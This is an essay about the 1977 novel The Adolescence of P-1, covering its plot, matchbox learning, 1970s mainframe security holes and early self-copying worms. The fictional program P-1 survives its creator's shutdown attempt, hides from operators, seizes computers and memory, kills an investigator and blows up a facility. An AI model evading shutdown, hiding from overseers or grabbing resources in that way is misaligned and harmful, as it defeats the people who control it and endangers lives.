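# The Adolescence of P-1: a self-taught program that spreads, hides and gathers resources

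## The novel, its author and its machines

*The Adolescence of P-1* is a 1977 science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Thomas J. Ryan. Its main character, Gregory Burgess, is a student who writes a program that breaks into large computers. The program copies itself from one machine to the next along the lines that connect them, learns from failed attempts, and hides from the machines' operators. Gregory tries to kill it and thinks he has. A few years later it contacts him at work. By then it has become a mind, goes by the name P-1, and wants his help getting more memory and a safe place to live.

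Most of the thinking computers in earlier science fiction sat in one room. P-1 is different, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Ryan, Thomas J*, because it is a network of subordinate copies of itself spread through the world's telecommunications. The same entry notes that John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* had dealt with the computer virus slightly earlier, in 1975. *Hide and Seek*, a Canadian television film of Ryan's book, followed in 1984.

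Macmillan published the hardcover in New York at $8.95, and Collier Books published a trade paperback at the same time, according to Author Wars' *The Adolescence of P-1*, a bibliographic record. Both ran to 280 pages. Kirkus Reviews (1977), a trade magazine that reviews books before publication, gave the release date as November 29, 1977. Some catalogues give January 1 instead, which looks like a default for a book whose month of publication is uncertain, and Author Wars lists the source for the Collier paperback's month as unknown. The Kirkus notice is much better evidence, because it ran in the November 1 issue, four weeks before the date it announces. Author Wars also lists a mass-market paperback from Ace in August 1979, at $2.25, and the last of the four editions, from Baen in July 1985. The Baen back cover, as Author Wars transcribes it, advertised the book as the source of the film.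 The novel has since gone out of print, so many people now know it through reviews and plot summaries, which don't always agree.

There is very little information about Ryan himself. Kirkus repeated a description of him, presumably the publisher's, as "a trouble-shooter in the computer industry". According to SF Encyclopedia, he was born in Canada on January 1, 1942, and later moved to the United States. It lists no other book by him. The entry in VIAF, the international library file, *Thomas Joseph Ryan écrivain canadien*, gives only the year of birth, so the day may be another default. An unsigned Goodreads biography, *Thomas J. Ryan*, adds that he was living in Garden Grove, California, in 1977, but gives no source. The same page credits him with books on David Bowie and dental health, which are surely by other Thomas Ryans.

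It is unclear whether Ryan studied at Waterloo, the Ontario university where the story begins. The reviewer James Davis Nicoll, who has lived on and off on that campus since 1961, wrote in 2014 of Ryan's "years at UW" as if they were a fact. In *Creeping Through the System*, Nicoll (2017) deduced from the novel that Ryan knew the university of the early 1970s very well. But in an essay for Reactor, a science fiction magazine, he reported that nobody at Waterloo knows anything about Ryan beyond his name, even though a campus paper reviewed the novel. If the birth year is right, Ryan turned 32 in 1974. He may have been a student there earlier, or an employee, or a troubleshooter who visited often. The technical detail in the book fits any of these.

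### Mainframes, terminals and telephone lines

The machines in the novel are mainframes, large central computers that each handled the computing for a whole organisation. A mainframe's cabinets filled a room, and a staff of operators looked after it. The University of Waterloo's *Into the computer era* reports that in 1964 the university boasted that its computer equipment had cost more than the building that housed it. Its IBM machines, some of the fastest in Canada in their day, stood in a laboratory with windows, called the Red Room. In the university's *The golden era of computing at Waterloo*, a former student remembers others crowding to the glass to watch the machines run.

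Most of the computers that P-1 invades belong to IBM's System/360 line, announced in 1964. Small and large models ran essentially the same instructions, so customers could keep their programs when they moved to a larger machine. This compatibility would help a break-in program run on different models just as it helped a payroll program. *1977 near-future thriller still* (2014) lists every computer's dependence on IBM among the things that date the book, along with tape reels and punched cards. That dependence does date the book, although IBM did have a strong hold on the mainframe market in the 1970s.

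Many users of such a machine punched their programs onto cards, one line to a card, handed the deck over a counter and came back later for the printout. Under the alternative, time-sharing, the computer worked on each person's program for a fraction of a second at a time, switching between them so quickly that each user seemed to have the whole machine. The users sat at terminals in the same building or at the far end of a telephone line. Alkema and McLaughlin (2007), in *407 E Printer*, a page of Waterloo's own computing history, recall a period when a typewriter passed for a usable terminal, with the user typing a line and the computer typing its answer on the same sheet of paper. Screens existed but were less common.

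Time-sharing also let people rent computing. Commercial bureaus sold it by the hour to anyone with an account and a terminal, and Gregory becomes one of their customers after he loses access to the university's machine. Waterloo adopted time-sharing rather late. Howard (2012) published a former faculty member's recollection of being embarrassed in 1971 that a university with ambitions in computer science had no time-sharing.

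When many people's programs share a machine, the supervisor, the part of the operating system that controls the machine, keeps them from interfering with each other. A System/360 processor ran in one of two states. Ordinary programs ran in the "problem state", in which the hardware blocked certain instructions, such as those that start a disk drive or change the protection on a block of memory. In the "supervisor state", all instructions were allowed. To read a disk, an ordinary program therefore had to issue a supervisor call, which suspended the program and passed control to the supervisor. The supervisor then read the disk on the program's behalf. On machines with storage protection, each block of 2,048 bytes also had a small numerical key, and a program could write only to blocks whose key matched its own. The supervisor had a master key that let it write to every block.

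In this novel, breaking into a mainframe means getting one's own instructions to run with the supervisor's privileges. A program that does this can read any file on the machine, alter the records of who has used what, and rewrite the supervisor itself. Kirkus compared access to the supervisor to access to a bank vault, and P-1 to a passkey for every bank in town. The magazine also expanded the name as "Privileged One", which fits the vocabulary of the time, since IBM's manuals used "privileged" for instructions that only the supervisor could execute.

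Core memory was the machine's main working memory. It consisted of tiny magnetic rings, called cores, strung on a grid of wires. Each ring held one bit, a 0 or a 1, depending on the direction in which a current had magnetised it. People counted core in K, or units of 1,024 bytes, because it was expensive and scarce. The top IBM machines in universities had about 3 megabytes, according to *Book Review*, a 2011 post on the PorPor Books Blog. Tapes and disks held far more, but a program had to be in core to run. This is why P-1 seeks core and Gregory measures its success by how much it has captured.

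Mainframes in different places could exchange data over the telephone system. A company with two offices might lease a line, a circuit that the telephone company kept open between them day and night. One machine could also reach another by dial-up, in which a modem turned the data into tones, an ordinary telephone call carried them, and a second modem turned them back into data. Each organisation had its own lines, and there was no single network with a list of members.

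The ARPANET, which the US Defense Department had commissioned for research, was the one general network of the modern kind. It cut messages into short packets and passed them from node to node. The network was tiny. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (Zakon, 1997) lists four host computers in 1969, one of them an IBM mainframe, then 62 in June 1974 and 111 in March 1977. The University of Washington's *The Internet* gives a consistent figure of 100 for 1975. Telenet, a public service that also sent messages in packets, opened in 1974.

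### The story

The novel opens in 1974 with Gregory drifting through his courses at Waterloo and paying more attention to girls than to marks. He discovers the university's System/360 and becomes obsessed with it. After reading a magazine article about a set of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses, he decides to write a program that will learn to capture the supervisor. He sets aside a hidden area of the computer's memory and labels it P-1, a name dull enough for the operators to overlook. There he develops a break-in program, which he calls The System. The university finds out and expels him.

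Gregory carries on, buying time on commercial machines at night and at weekends, Bob Williamson writes in *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018), part of a series by the computer security company Palo Alto Networks on books worth reading in the field. Gregory adds routines that help the program escape notice. The program then works, taking 114 systems on its first day, according to Kirkus. Gregory fears that someone will trace it to him, so he sends a second program to shut it down. The System stops answering his commands, and he believes the shutdown has worked.

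The program is still running, and over the following years it spreads, educates itself, and gets into the telephone switching systems. P-1, at first the name of an area of memory in one computer, becomes the name of the whole program. P-1 works out that the main threats to it are power cuts and people.

Gregory has meanwhile become a programmer at American File Drawer, a firm that sells computing services to other companies. One day its mainframe suspends all work and types CALL GREGORY on the operator's typewriter. At first he thinks someone at another site is playing a joke. When he types the old status command, his own program answers, and they begin a conversation.

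P-1 has learned of an experimental memory, Crysto, that is faster than core and large enough to hold all of P-1 in one place. It supplies the money. Gregory and his girlfriend Linda, by now his wife, set up a company and recruit the inventor, Dr. Hundley, to build a unit of 4 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the memory of a top university mainframe. (Kirkus calls the technology "cryogenic storage", which may be where the name comes from.)

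P-1 also wants Pi-Delta, a secret Defense Department installation in West Virginia that has three linked mainframes and can run for long periods without outside supplies. P-1 has got into the system but can't take control of it. A Navy investigator, Burke, traces the intrusion to Gregory. Under threat of prison, Gregory and Hundley go to Pi-Delta and arrange for P-1 to work there as a guard. P-1 later decides that Burke is dangerous and kills him.

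The military concludes that P-1 is unstable and attacks the building. P-1 tries to send itself out over the microwave links, but the attackers destroy the antennas. It holds the soldiers off for a time with explosives that the facility's designers had planted for its defence, then stops resisting to save lives. Once inside, the soldiers start laying charges around the computer and kill Gregory when he tries to stop them. P-1 then sets off the remaining explosives and brings down the building.

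Some months later, Linda goes back to the computer room at Waterloo and types "p 1" on a terminal. Nothing happens. As she is leaving, the terminal prints OOLCAY ITAY, which is pig Latin for "cool it".

### Where the accounts disagree

Several of the differences between summaries are small. Palo Alto Networks' reviewer says Gregory was "forced to drop out", while Nicoll and the PorPor blog's *Book Review* say the university expelled him. Accounts of the offence also differ, even within Nicoll's own writing. In 2017 he wrote that Gregory hoarded files and resources that weren't his, while in the Reactor essay the spread of the program gives Gregory away. Both could be true. Williamson quotes the program's last status report as showing 114 systems and then translates it as 144, which is probably a typing error, since Kirkus also gives 114.

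A more important disagreement is over how Gregory and his program part. In Williamson's telling, the program falls silent, and Gregory decides that it is time to grow up and forgets about it without trying to kill it. Kirkus, writing in 1977, has P-1 surviving its creator's "desperate attempts to scuttle it". Only in the Kirkus version, then, does the program outlive a deliberate shutdown. That version deserves more trust here because it is the earlier of the two, and the killer program is too specific an episode for a reviewer to have invented, whereas a short retelling could easily leave it out.

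Sources differ on when the scene at American File Drawer takes place. *Book Review* places it in late 1976. Other summaries put it in 1977, three years after the release, and Williamson gives the same interval but sets the novel as a whole in 1976. A second part that opens in late 1976 and continues into 1977 would explain most of these differences.

At its height, P-1 occupies either 20,000 or 23,000 computers, depending on the account. One figure may be a rounding of the other, or they may come from different points in the story, since P-1 keeps growing. Accounts also differ on its territory, which is variously given as nearly every computer in the United States, "a number of systems in North America" (*Book Review*), and the world's mainframes (Williamson).

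A more serious problem with Williamson's account is that it puts all 23,000 machines on the ARPANET. By Zakon's count, that is about two hundred times the number of hosts the network had in March 1977, and the Internet that grew out of it did not reach 23,000 hosts until 1987. The mistake may be Ryan's or Williamson's, but the other accounts don't rely on the ARPANET. Kirkus describes the program infiltrating every system linked to a captured machine, and SF Encyclopedia describes it spreading through the telecommunications system at large. In the mid-1970s that meant leased lines and dial-up calls, which is how business mainframes were connected.

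## How the program learns

Gregory gets his method from a friend, Mike, who once boasted that he could explain how to teach a matchbox to win at tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses). When asked about it again, Mike describes a row of matchboxes with coloured beads inside. A bead shaken out of a box decides the move, and the boxes' opponent adds beads when the boxes win and removes beads when they lose. Mike half remembers this from an issue of *Scientific American* published about four years earlier.

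Mike must mean *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (1962), from Martin Gardner's column on mathematical games. The article was twelve years old by 1974. Mike also gets the design wrong, although Gregory's program still works. He gives each possible move its own box, with two colours of bead for yes and no, whereas in the real machine each box stands for a position and each colour for a move.

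The column's opening, which Mike leaves out, is closer to Ryan's plot than the matchboxes are. Gardner began with a short story by Ambrose Bierce in which a chess-playing robot strangles its inventor, then turned to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's fears about handing government decisions to machines. Gardner wrote that learning machines posed the greatest threat of unpredictable behaviour, because they do what they have learned rather than what someone told them to do, and the programmer soon no longer knows what is inside them.

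### The matchbox machine

Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, built the machine and named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. He first described it in a 1961 essay, which Gardner drew on. Michie set out the bead rules again in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), and they match Gardner's.

MENACE always moves first. Each box stands for one position that the first player can face, and has a drawing of it on the front. Michie treated positions that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the board as the same, which left 287. Gardner gave the number of boxes as 300, and *MENACE* (2015), which accompanies a version for web browsers, gives it as 304. To get a move, the human opponent finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The first bead to reach a V-shaped partition at the front decides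 the move, and the box stays open until the game ends. If MENACE wins, the opponent adds three beads to each open box, in the same colour as the bead that decided the move. If the game is a draw, the opponent adds one. If MENACE loses, the opponent removes the deciding bead from each open box.

An empty board has nine squares but only three different opening moves: a corner, an edge or the centre. The opening box therefore starts with four white beads, four lilac and four gold, and each move has a chance of 4/12, or 1/3. Suppose a white bead comes out, so MENACE takes a corner, and it wins the game. Three more white beads go in, so the box holds seven white beads out of 15. The chance of a corner rises to 7/15, and the chances of an edge and the centre each drop to 4/15. If MENACE had lost, the box would hold three white beads out of 11, and the chance of a corner would be 3/11.

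Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads of each colour (three for the third move of the game, two for the fifth and one for the seventh), so the same bonus or penalty shifts the odds more. Michie wanted this because a move near the end of a game probably has more effect on the result.

| Chance of playing the same move again | Opening box, 4 beads for each of 3 moves | Seventh-move box, 1 bead for each of 3 moves |
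|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4/12 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| After a win | 7/15 (47%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| After a draw | 5/13 (38%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| After a defeat | 3/11 (27%) | 0/2 (0%) |

A move that has lost its last bead can't come back, since a box only gains beads in colours that it plays.

Michie's first tournament against MENACE lasted 220 games over two days. Gardner wrote that the machine had stopped opening anywhere but the corner after "17 moves", but he must have meant games, because MENACE makes only a few moves in a game and emptying the box of its eight lilac and gold beads takes at least eight losses. After the twentieth game, MENACE was drawing consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves, which worked until the machine learned to deal with them too. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

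Michie also simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about a game a second. When both sides learned, both came close to expert play within a few hundred games. A learner facing random play did worse and never became infallible. Michie attributed this to reinforcements that were too strong, so that early games biased the program's choices in ways that later games never entirely corrected.

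### Break-ins as a game

"Science Fiction's Intelligent Computers" (BYTE magazine, September 1981, pp. 200–214) gives the fullest account of how Gregory applies this. Its author, Donald Byrd, who worked in academic computing at Indiana University, quotes several of Ryan's technical passages.

In Gregory's first program, the opponent is the supervisor and the moves are subroutines, short pieces of code that each try something. When a subroutine's effectiveness falls to zero, the program automatically replaces it with one of the alternates stored on nearly four reels of magnetic tape. In the same way, the matchbox machine stops making a move when the beads of that move's colour run out.

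The System, his second learning program, has the broader goal of acquiring as much storage on other computers as it can without interrupting their work. Its secondary goal is to avoid detection. It is supposed to delete itself if the host machine's operation requires that. The System records each failed attempt on a new computer and adjusts its next attempt. When an attempt succeeds, it sets up another P-1 area on that computer and copies in itself and everything it has learned.

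The copying is the soundest part of the scheme. All that MENACE has learned is in its bead counts, so anyone who filled a second set of boxes to match would have a second experienced player without playing another 220 games. Two copies could also pool what they learned afterwards by adding up the changes in their counts. But P-1's copies would need to keep exchanging messages to do this, and an operator might notice any of those messages.

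Whether the learning would work depends first on how Gregory describes the problem. Michie's method needs few enough choice-points for someone to list them all. Gardner found that even chess on the smallest board that allowed every legal move was far too complex for a matchbox machine. A computer has far more possible states. One 2,048-byte block of its memory can hold 2^16,384 different patterns of bits, a number with nearly 5,000 digits, so the program could not have a box for every state of the target computer.

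A coarser description would be enough, though. Gregory could group targets by model and version of the operating system, and give each group a box of beads with one colour for each known method of attack. With five methods and four beads for each, every method starts with a 1/5 chance of being chosen. One success raises a method's chance to 7/23, or 30%, and one failure lowers it to 3/19, or 16%. If at least one method works on a given version, a program like this would soon favour it.

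The program would also get a clear and immediate signal when a break-in succeeded, because privileged instructions would start to work. Failure is more of a problem. MENACE could lose game after game and have only a few beads removed, but a failed break-in may crash the host and the program with it, or get the programmer expelled. Avoiding detection is even harder to learn by trial and error, because the operators may notice something days after the mistake that gave the program away, and a copy they delete can't learn from that mistake.

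The tapes are hard to believe too. Byrd estimated that four full reels would hold about 800,000 lines of code. At a hundred lines a day, Gregory would need almost 22 years to write them. Most of the alternates would have to be small variations that another program generated, and the novel doesn't describe such a program until later.

### A program that rewrites itself

Gardner gave his readers a simpler game, hexapawn, which has three pawns a side on a board of nine squares and needs only 24 matchboxes. If a box is empty, the machine resigns, because no one put any other moves in. Matchbox learning chooses between known options, but P-1 has to come up with new ones.

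Ryan fills this gap with two components. A "routine analyzer" takes any block of machine instructions and works out its function. A "routine generator" writes machine language to perform a required function. According to the novel, the generator supplies creativity.

Changing its own code would have been easy for P-1, because a System/360 kept instructions and data in the same core memory, and a program could overwrite its instructions as easily as its data. The hard part is finding a change that makes the program better. *Computers and Automata*, written when only a few simple learning programs existed, makes the same distinction about a general learning program that would modify and extend itself as it went along: existing machines already had the means for this, but a program that could use them would need "some entirely new ideas".

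In 1958 R. M. Friedberg of IBM tried a similar experiment. He simulated a small computer whose 64-instruction program changed by trial and error, and rewarded the instructions present when it succeeded. The program learned a few trivial tasks, but took far longer than picking whole programs at random would have. Beads work because a slight change in their mixture changes the play only slightly, whereas changing one instruction usually makes a program fail, and the failure doesn't show what to try next.

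Ryan also makes the analyser too capable. It handles "any block", but mathematicians had shown by the 1950s that no procedure can work out what every possible program does. A tool that handled many ordinary routines would have been possible, and useful to Gregory. Today's language models can do the generator's job of writing working programs from a plain description, but they learned to do it from enormous quantities of human-written code and text, whereas Gregory's generator is running before P-1 has read anything.

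By the time P-1 holds 7,700 systems, it keeps a history file of its past decisions, which it analyses to guide future ones. Any learning program needs something like this. According to Palo Alto Networks' review, P-1 also comes across Gregory's name while improving its own code, in the comments that programmers leave for human readers. An assembler drops comments when it produces machine language, so P-1 must have found a copy of the original source.

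### Learning to read

By the time P-1 contacts Gregory, it writes English like a native speaker. Publishers and newspapers had begun to set type by computer, so P-1 could get their texts by entering those machines. It has read the complete works of Shakespeare, Conan Doyle and Faulkner, among others, and reads the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* every day. P-1 attributes its mind to something like hunger and fear, but these would not teach it what sentences mean.

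Byrd concentrated on how P-1 learns, comparing it with Spartacus, the computer in James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), which experts train by giving it harder and harder problems. Spartacus learns a great deal but, as far as the novel shows, no English. P-1 starts with no knowledge of language or the world and has no teacher after it breaks away from Gregory, yet it ends up far ahead of Spartacus. Byrd thought Spartacus's achievements were about right for its circumstances, so he called P-1's "wildly improbable".

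Real programs in 1981 supported Byrd's doubts. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had taught itself to play very well, but only over thousands of games. Patrick Winston's program could learn to recognise an arch from examples, but a teacher had to tell it which examples were arches. No one could write a program that understood English as well as an eight-year-old, or one that could learn to. Byrd accepted that a machine with a child's English might improve by reading children's books, but he didn't see how P-1 could reach that level. It could look up every word in a dictionary, but the people who built early translation programs had tried that and found it didn't produce understanding.

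He also denied that P-1's size would help. He estimated that its 20,195 computers together had about 250 times the power of the CYBER 205, the largest supercomputer of the day, though he said the true figure might be 25 or 2,500. He gave the example of chess, which a machine could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation. There are at least 10^120 continuations, and a CYBER 205 would need some 10^105 years to examine them, so 250 times the power would still not make this feasible.

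The chess example only counts against exhaustive search, which a program can avoid by learning. Gardner had predicted in 1962 that a chess machine playing against itself would quickly gain more experience than any human player. *Chess-Learning Machine*, a post on the US Chess forum, compares his prediction with AlphaZero, the program that learned chess in 2017 by playing itself.

Byrd's deepest complaint was that Ryan, like other writers about thinking machines, misunderstood intelligence. He believed that creativity and judgment result from the organisation of a whole system, and argued that a programmer therefore can't add creativity as a component. He borrowed an illustration from Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A time-sharing system becomes very slow at about 35 users, but no one can change the 35 to 60, because the limit results from how the whole system is organised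 and the number isn't stored anywhere. If Byrd was right, a routine generator that supplies creativity is a mistake in principle.

He suggested that Ryan could have made the book somewhat more plausible by setting it in the 1990s, replacing the IBM 360s with imaginary 390s and making Gregory a genius. (IBM released a real System/390 in 1990.) This suggestion doesn't fit well with his other argument, because if computing power doesn't lead to intelligence, better IBM machines wouldn't help much.

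### Byrd's objections after language models

Byrd was wrong to expect that a program left alone with the newspapers would get nothing out of them. A large language model starts with no vocabulary or grammar. It predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts itself slightly to make that word more likely. By 2025, programs trained mainly in this way could converse in fluent English on almost any subject. People still argue about whether these programs understand what they read, but Byrd defined an intelligent machine as one whose behaviour we would call intelligent in a human.

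In principle, matchboxes could play this guessing game, with one box for every run of five words and one colour for every word that might come next. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words would require 10^20 boxes, and almost all of them would stay unused because no one has ever written those five words in a row. A language model replaces the boxes with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Every sentence uses the same parameters, so practice on one sentence improves the guesses on others like it. This removes the need to meet Michie's condition that someone must be able to list the choice-points.

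Predicting the next word also gives a program feedback that P-1 lacks. P-1 succeeds by acquiring storage and fails by being noticed, and neither result shows whether it has understood a line of *Hamlet*. Reading an operator's memo about a security check might help P-1, but the feedback would come much later, if at all, and as a single success or failure. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback on every word, which would be nearly 900,000 times in Shakespeare's complete works alone.

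Current systems do use trial and error in Michie's sense. The University of Göttingen's *MENACE* describes the matchbox method as an early form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning in 2025 to train its R1 model, rewarding answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check. But DeepSeek started from a model that had already been trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. P-1 learns in the opposite order, starting with trial and error and somehow acquiring language later.

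Byrd was right that creativity wouldn't come from a single module. A language model has no creativity routine, and its abilities are spread across its parameters, much as the 35-user limit in Hofstadter's example results from the whole operating system. Byrd was also right that P-1's hardware was inadequate, although size matters much more than he thought.

By a rough calculation, P-1 has far too little text and computing power to train even a small modern language model. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, is very small by current standards and would fit into the 5.8 gigabytes that P-1 holds. Google trained it on two trillion tokens. Three large newspapers a day for two years might come to a few hundred million words, thousands of times less. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.2 × 10^22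 operations in this case. A CYBER 205 could do at most about 400 million operations a second, so 250 of them could do 10^11. At that speed the training would take P-1 about 3,800 years, or 380 if Byrd's highest estimate of its power is right, whereas in the novel it has a little over two.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are based on an average System/360 performing five million operations a second, more than most models in the line could manage. They also leave out the time needed to send data over telephone lines. The computers would have to share their adjustments continually as they trained. Over a fast leased line of the period, at 9,600 bits a second, a single exchange of a billion parameters would take more than nine days, even at one byte each.

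## How the program takes over computers and spreads

On each computer, the System breaks into the supervisor, copies itself and what it has learned into a hidden area of memory, and follows every communications line it can find to the next machine. According to *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014*, Gregory releases the System on a large network in Chicago after it fails at Waterloo, and expects it to wither away.

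The last status report Gregory gets, as quoted in Palo Alto Networks' review, lists 266,098K of memory taken from the 114 computers. That averages about 2.3 megabytes per machine, which is hard to believe. *The ADEPT 50 Timesharing System* (Linde, 1969) describes a medium-sized System/360 with only about 260,000 bytes of core for all its users, about a ninth of that average.

At one site the program takes 18 megabytes out of 48 without slowing the computer down. No ordinary System/360 could have had so much core memory, because its 24-bit addresses could only reach 16 megabytes. Ryan may have been adding up several machines or counting disk space, which was far more plentiful (Linde's machine had over 250 million bytes of it). By the time P-1 contacts Gregory, it has 5.8 gigabytes from 20,195 computers, an average of less than 300K each. This is more realistic, and is about an eighth of what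 P-1 took from the average machine on the first day.

### Weak points in the supervisor

The hardware could not detect when the supervisor had mistakenly let an ordinary program into the supervisor state. A program making a supervisor call supplied information, such as where in memory to put some data. If the supervisor used this information without checking it, the program could gain the supervisor's privileges.

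Programmers who used IBM's OS/360 remember that breaking into the system was easy. On a mailing list about old computers, Paul Koning recalled finding a hole about a month after he wrote his first program for the system. Exploiting it took a couple of dozen lines of code, and the method still worked on a later release when he was in graduate school. In a reply, Jon (2015) described a different hole, which he called "the classic breakin". In both cases the supervisor accepted something from an ordinary program that it should have checked or refused. Jon said the hole he described was very simple to fix, but many systems didn't have the fix. He also remembered that the file of valid account numbers was often unprotected, so anyone could print it.

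These are memories from some forty years later, but security studies of the 1970s support them. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force published a vulnerability analysis of Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had taken security much more seriously than most. Karger and Schell still found ways in through its hardware, software and operating procedures. They found one flaw while experimenting with a program that repeatedly attempted forbidden operations to see whether the hardware ever allowed one. This resembles Gregory's trial and error, although people had to recognise how the flaw could be used.

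Two years later, C. R. Attanasio and two colleagues at IBM published a study of break-ins to VM/370, an IBM system that gave each user what looked like a private computer. Most of the weaknesses they reported involved input and output, the work for which ordinary programs most often need the supervisor.

The first step of P-1's cycle is believable, and it requires less learning than Ryan describes. Thousands of customers ran the same few IBM operating systems, so one exploitable flaw would have given access to a great many machines. Gregory could have found the flaw himself and written the method for exploiting it into the program. P-1 would then need to learn only when it reached a system where his method didn't work.

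Sheldon (2015), in *Fiction->History*, remembered thinking the novel far-fetched when it came out in 1977, because he knew Univac's Exec 8 operating system well and believed that such a program couldn't succeed on it. He assumed that other mainframe systems were about as resistant. But John Walker's guessing game ANIMAL had already spread among Univac computers running Exec 8 in 1975. Whenever someone played it, a companion routine copied the game into every directory that the player was allowed to change, and people then carried it to other sites on tape. ANIMAL spread without breaking through Exec 8's defences, so it doesn't refute Sheldon's opinion of them.

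### Getting onto the next machine

Supervisor privileges on one computer give a program no rights on another. P-1 must get some of its code running on the second computer before it can attack the supervisor there.

Mainframes of the time offered a way to do this. Under remote job entry, a distant office sent its programs over a telephone line, and the computer ran them as if someone had handed in the cards in person. A captured mainframe could imitate such an office. It would need a valid account number on the other machine, which it could look for in the jobs its own users sent there. Once the program had arrived, it could get more account numbers from an unprotected account file like the one Jon remembered.

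Jobs that submitted further jobs were not new either. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (Cross, 2019) quotes a message in which Paul Winalski recalled that OS/360 jobs that resubmitted themselves were well known in IBM computer rooms in the 1960s. They eventually filled the queue and crashed the system. P-1 would have to send its jobs to a different machine and do so sparingly.

The telephone equipment would have been more of an obstacle. A modem of the period could answer a call by itself, but a computer needed a separate automatic calling unit to place one. Without that unit, an operator had to dial. P-1 would therefore have depended at first on lines that were already open and on the minority of machines that could dial out. This may be why Ryan has it discover the telephone switching systems later.

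### How fast it grows

According to Kirkus Reviews, P-1 grows from 1 machine to 114 on its first day. That is about 6.8 doublings (log2 114), or one every three and a half hours. P-1 then takes three years to grow from 114 machines to 20,000, which is only about 7.5 more doublings, each taking nearly five months. Some accounts say it contacts Gregory in late 1976, in which case each of these later doublings takes about three and a half months.

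If the three-year figure is right, P-1 grew about a thousand times more slowly after the first day. At its original pace, it would have reached 20,000 computers about 26 hours later.

A shortage of computers would slow P-1 at the end, but it can't account for three years. In the simplest model of growth in a limited population, the number of new captures per hour is rI(1 − I/N), where I is the number of machines already captured, N is the number P-1 can ever capture, and r is the growth rate when almost every machine is still free. P-1's growth on the first day implies an r of about 0.2 per hour. If N is 20,000, P-1 would capture half of the machines within about 26 hours after the first day and 99% within about two days after it, because the term in brackets has little effect until P-1 has a large share of the machines.

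The model assumes that any machine can reach any other, whereas a mainframe of the 1970s had lines to only a few. If the mainframes instead formed a square grid, each with lines to its four neighbours, the number within n steps of the first, counting the first, would be 2n² + 2n + 1. That gives 113 machines after seven steps, almost exactly the total for the first day, and 20,201 after 100 steps. At seven steps a day, 100 steps would take P-1 about two weeks. Real networks were less regular, but fewer links alone would be unlikely to turn days into years.

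Differences between machines are a better explanation. The computers P-1 took on its first day could all be reached from one network in Chicago, so they were probably much alike and already connected. To go further, it had to find routes into other organisations' networks and new attacks for other operating systems. A computer from a different manufacturer couldn't run its instructions, so P-1 would have to translate itself first. It also has orders to avoid detection, which is a good reason to leave a machine alone until it has a safe way in.

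Copying would also slow P-1 down. Its history file grows until it fills 115 megabytes across two dozen systems. Sending it to one new machine over a leased line at 9,600 bits a second would take more than a day. P-1 could not send the file with every copy, so from then on a new copy would have to start with a summary and fetch the rest from the other machines.

### Real programs that spread themselves

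The computer scientist Eugene Spafford proposed definitions of worms and viruses in 1989 and repeated them in his 2003 paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. A worm can run independently and send a fully working version of itself to other machines, while a virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. By these definitions, The System is a worm, although many summaries of the novel call it a virus.

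Creeper, the first well-known program of this kind, came six years before the novel. Bob Thomas wrote it in 1971 at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a company that helped build the ARPANET. It ran on DEC PDP-10 computers under the TENEX operating system. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another TENEX machine, move there with its files, and carry on running. The original occupied one machine at a time. A version by Ray Tomlinson sometimes copied itself as well, and a second program, Reaper, moved through the network looking for copies and logging them out. Only 28 machines on the ARPANET ran TENEX, and their operators had agreed to the experiment.

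John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Most of them stood idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote programs, which they called worms, that could run across these idle machines. They called the part of a worm on each machine a segment. A segment sent a message to one machine after another until it found an idle one. It then sent that machine a request to restart over the network and load a copy of the segment. The worms didn't break into machines. An Alto couldn't take control of another that was busy, and the worms had no code for writing to a disk, so they couldn't damage anyone's files.

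The segments of these worms worked together, and in that respect the worms were closer to P-1 than any of the others. If one segment disappeared, the rest found another machine and replaced it. The new segment usually received a copy of the running program, including any information it had collected. One worm was an alarm clock that telephoned people at times they had chosen, and each new segment got the current list of calls. P-1 passes on what it has learned in much the same way.

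The segments needed many messages to keep track of each other, though, because each one regularly sent its status to every other. A worm with n segments needs n(n − 1) messages for each round of updates. Many of the PARC worms had only three or four segments, and four segments need 12 messages. P-1 would need 12,882 for its first 114 machines and about 400 million for 20,000, so it would need some kind of hierarchy in which most copies send their status to only a few central ones.

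The worms were also hard to control. Shoch and Hupp left a small one running overnight and came back to find dozens of machines dead. They guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way to another machine. Each computer that loaded it crashed, so the worm remained incomplete and kept searching for replacements. Some of the remaining segments were on machines behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had built in a message that would stop every worm, and it worked, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. After more work on the controls, some worms ran without trouble for weeks.

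They also found that a break in the network could make a worm grow. If someone disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and replace it. Once the cable was reconnected, there would be two worms. P-1 would have this problem whenever a telephone line failed, if it replaced its lost copies in the same way.

Like P-1, the Christmas Tree program ran on IBM mainframes. It spread in December 1987. A student at the University of Clausthal in West Germany wrote it and said he meant it to send greetings to his friends there. It arrived as a message inviting the user to run it. If the user did, it drew a Christmas tree on the screen while sending itself to every address in the user's files. Virus Bulletin (1990) dates the first known case to December 9. The program crossed from the European academic network to BITNET, its American counterpart,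 and reached IBM's private network, VNet, on December 15. By December 17 it had brought VNet to a halt.

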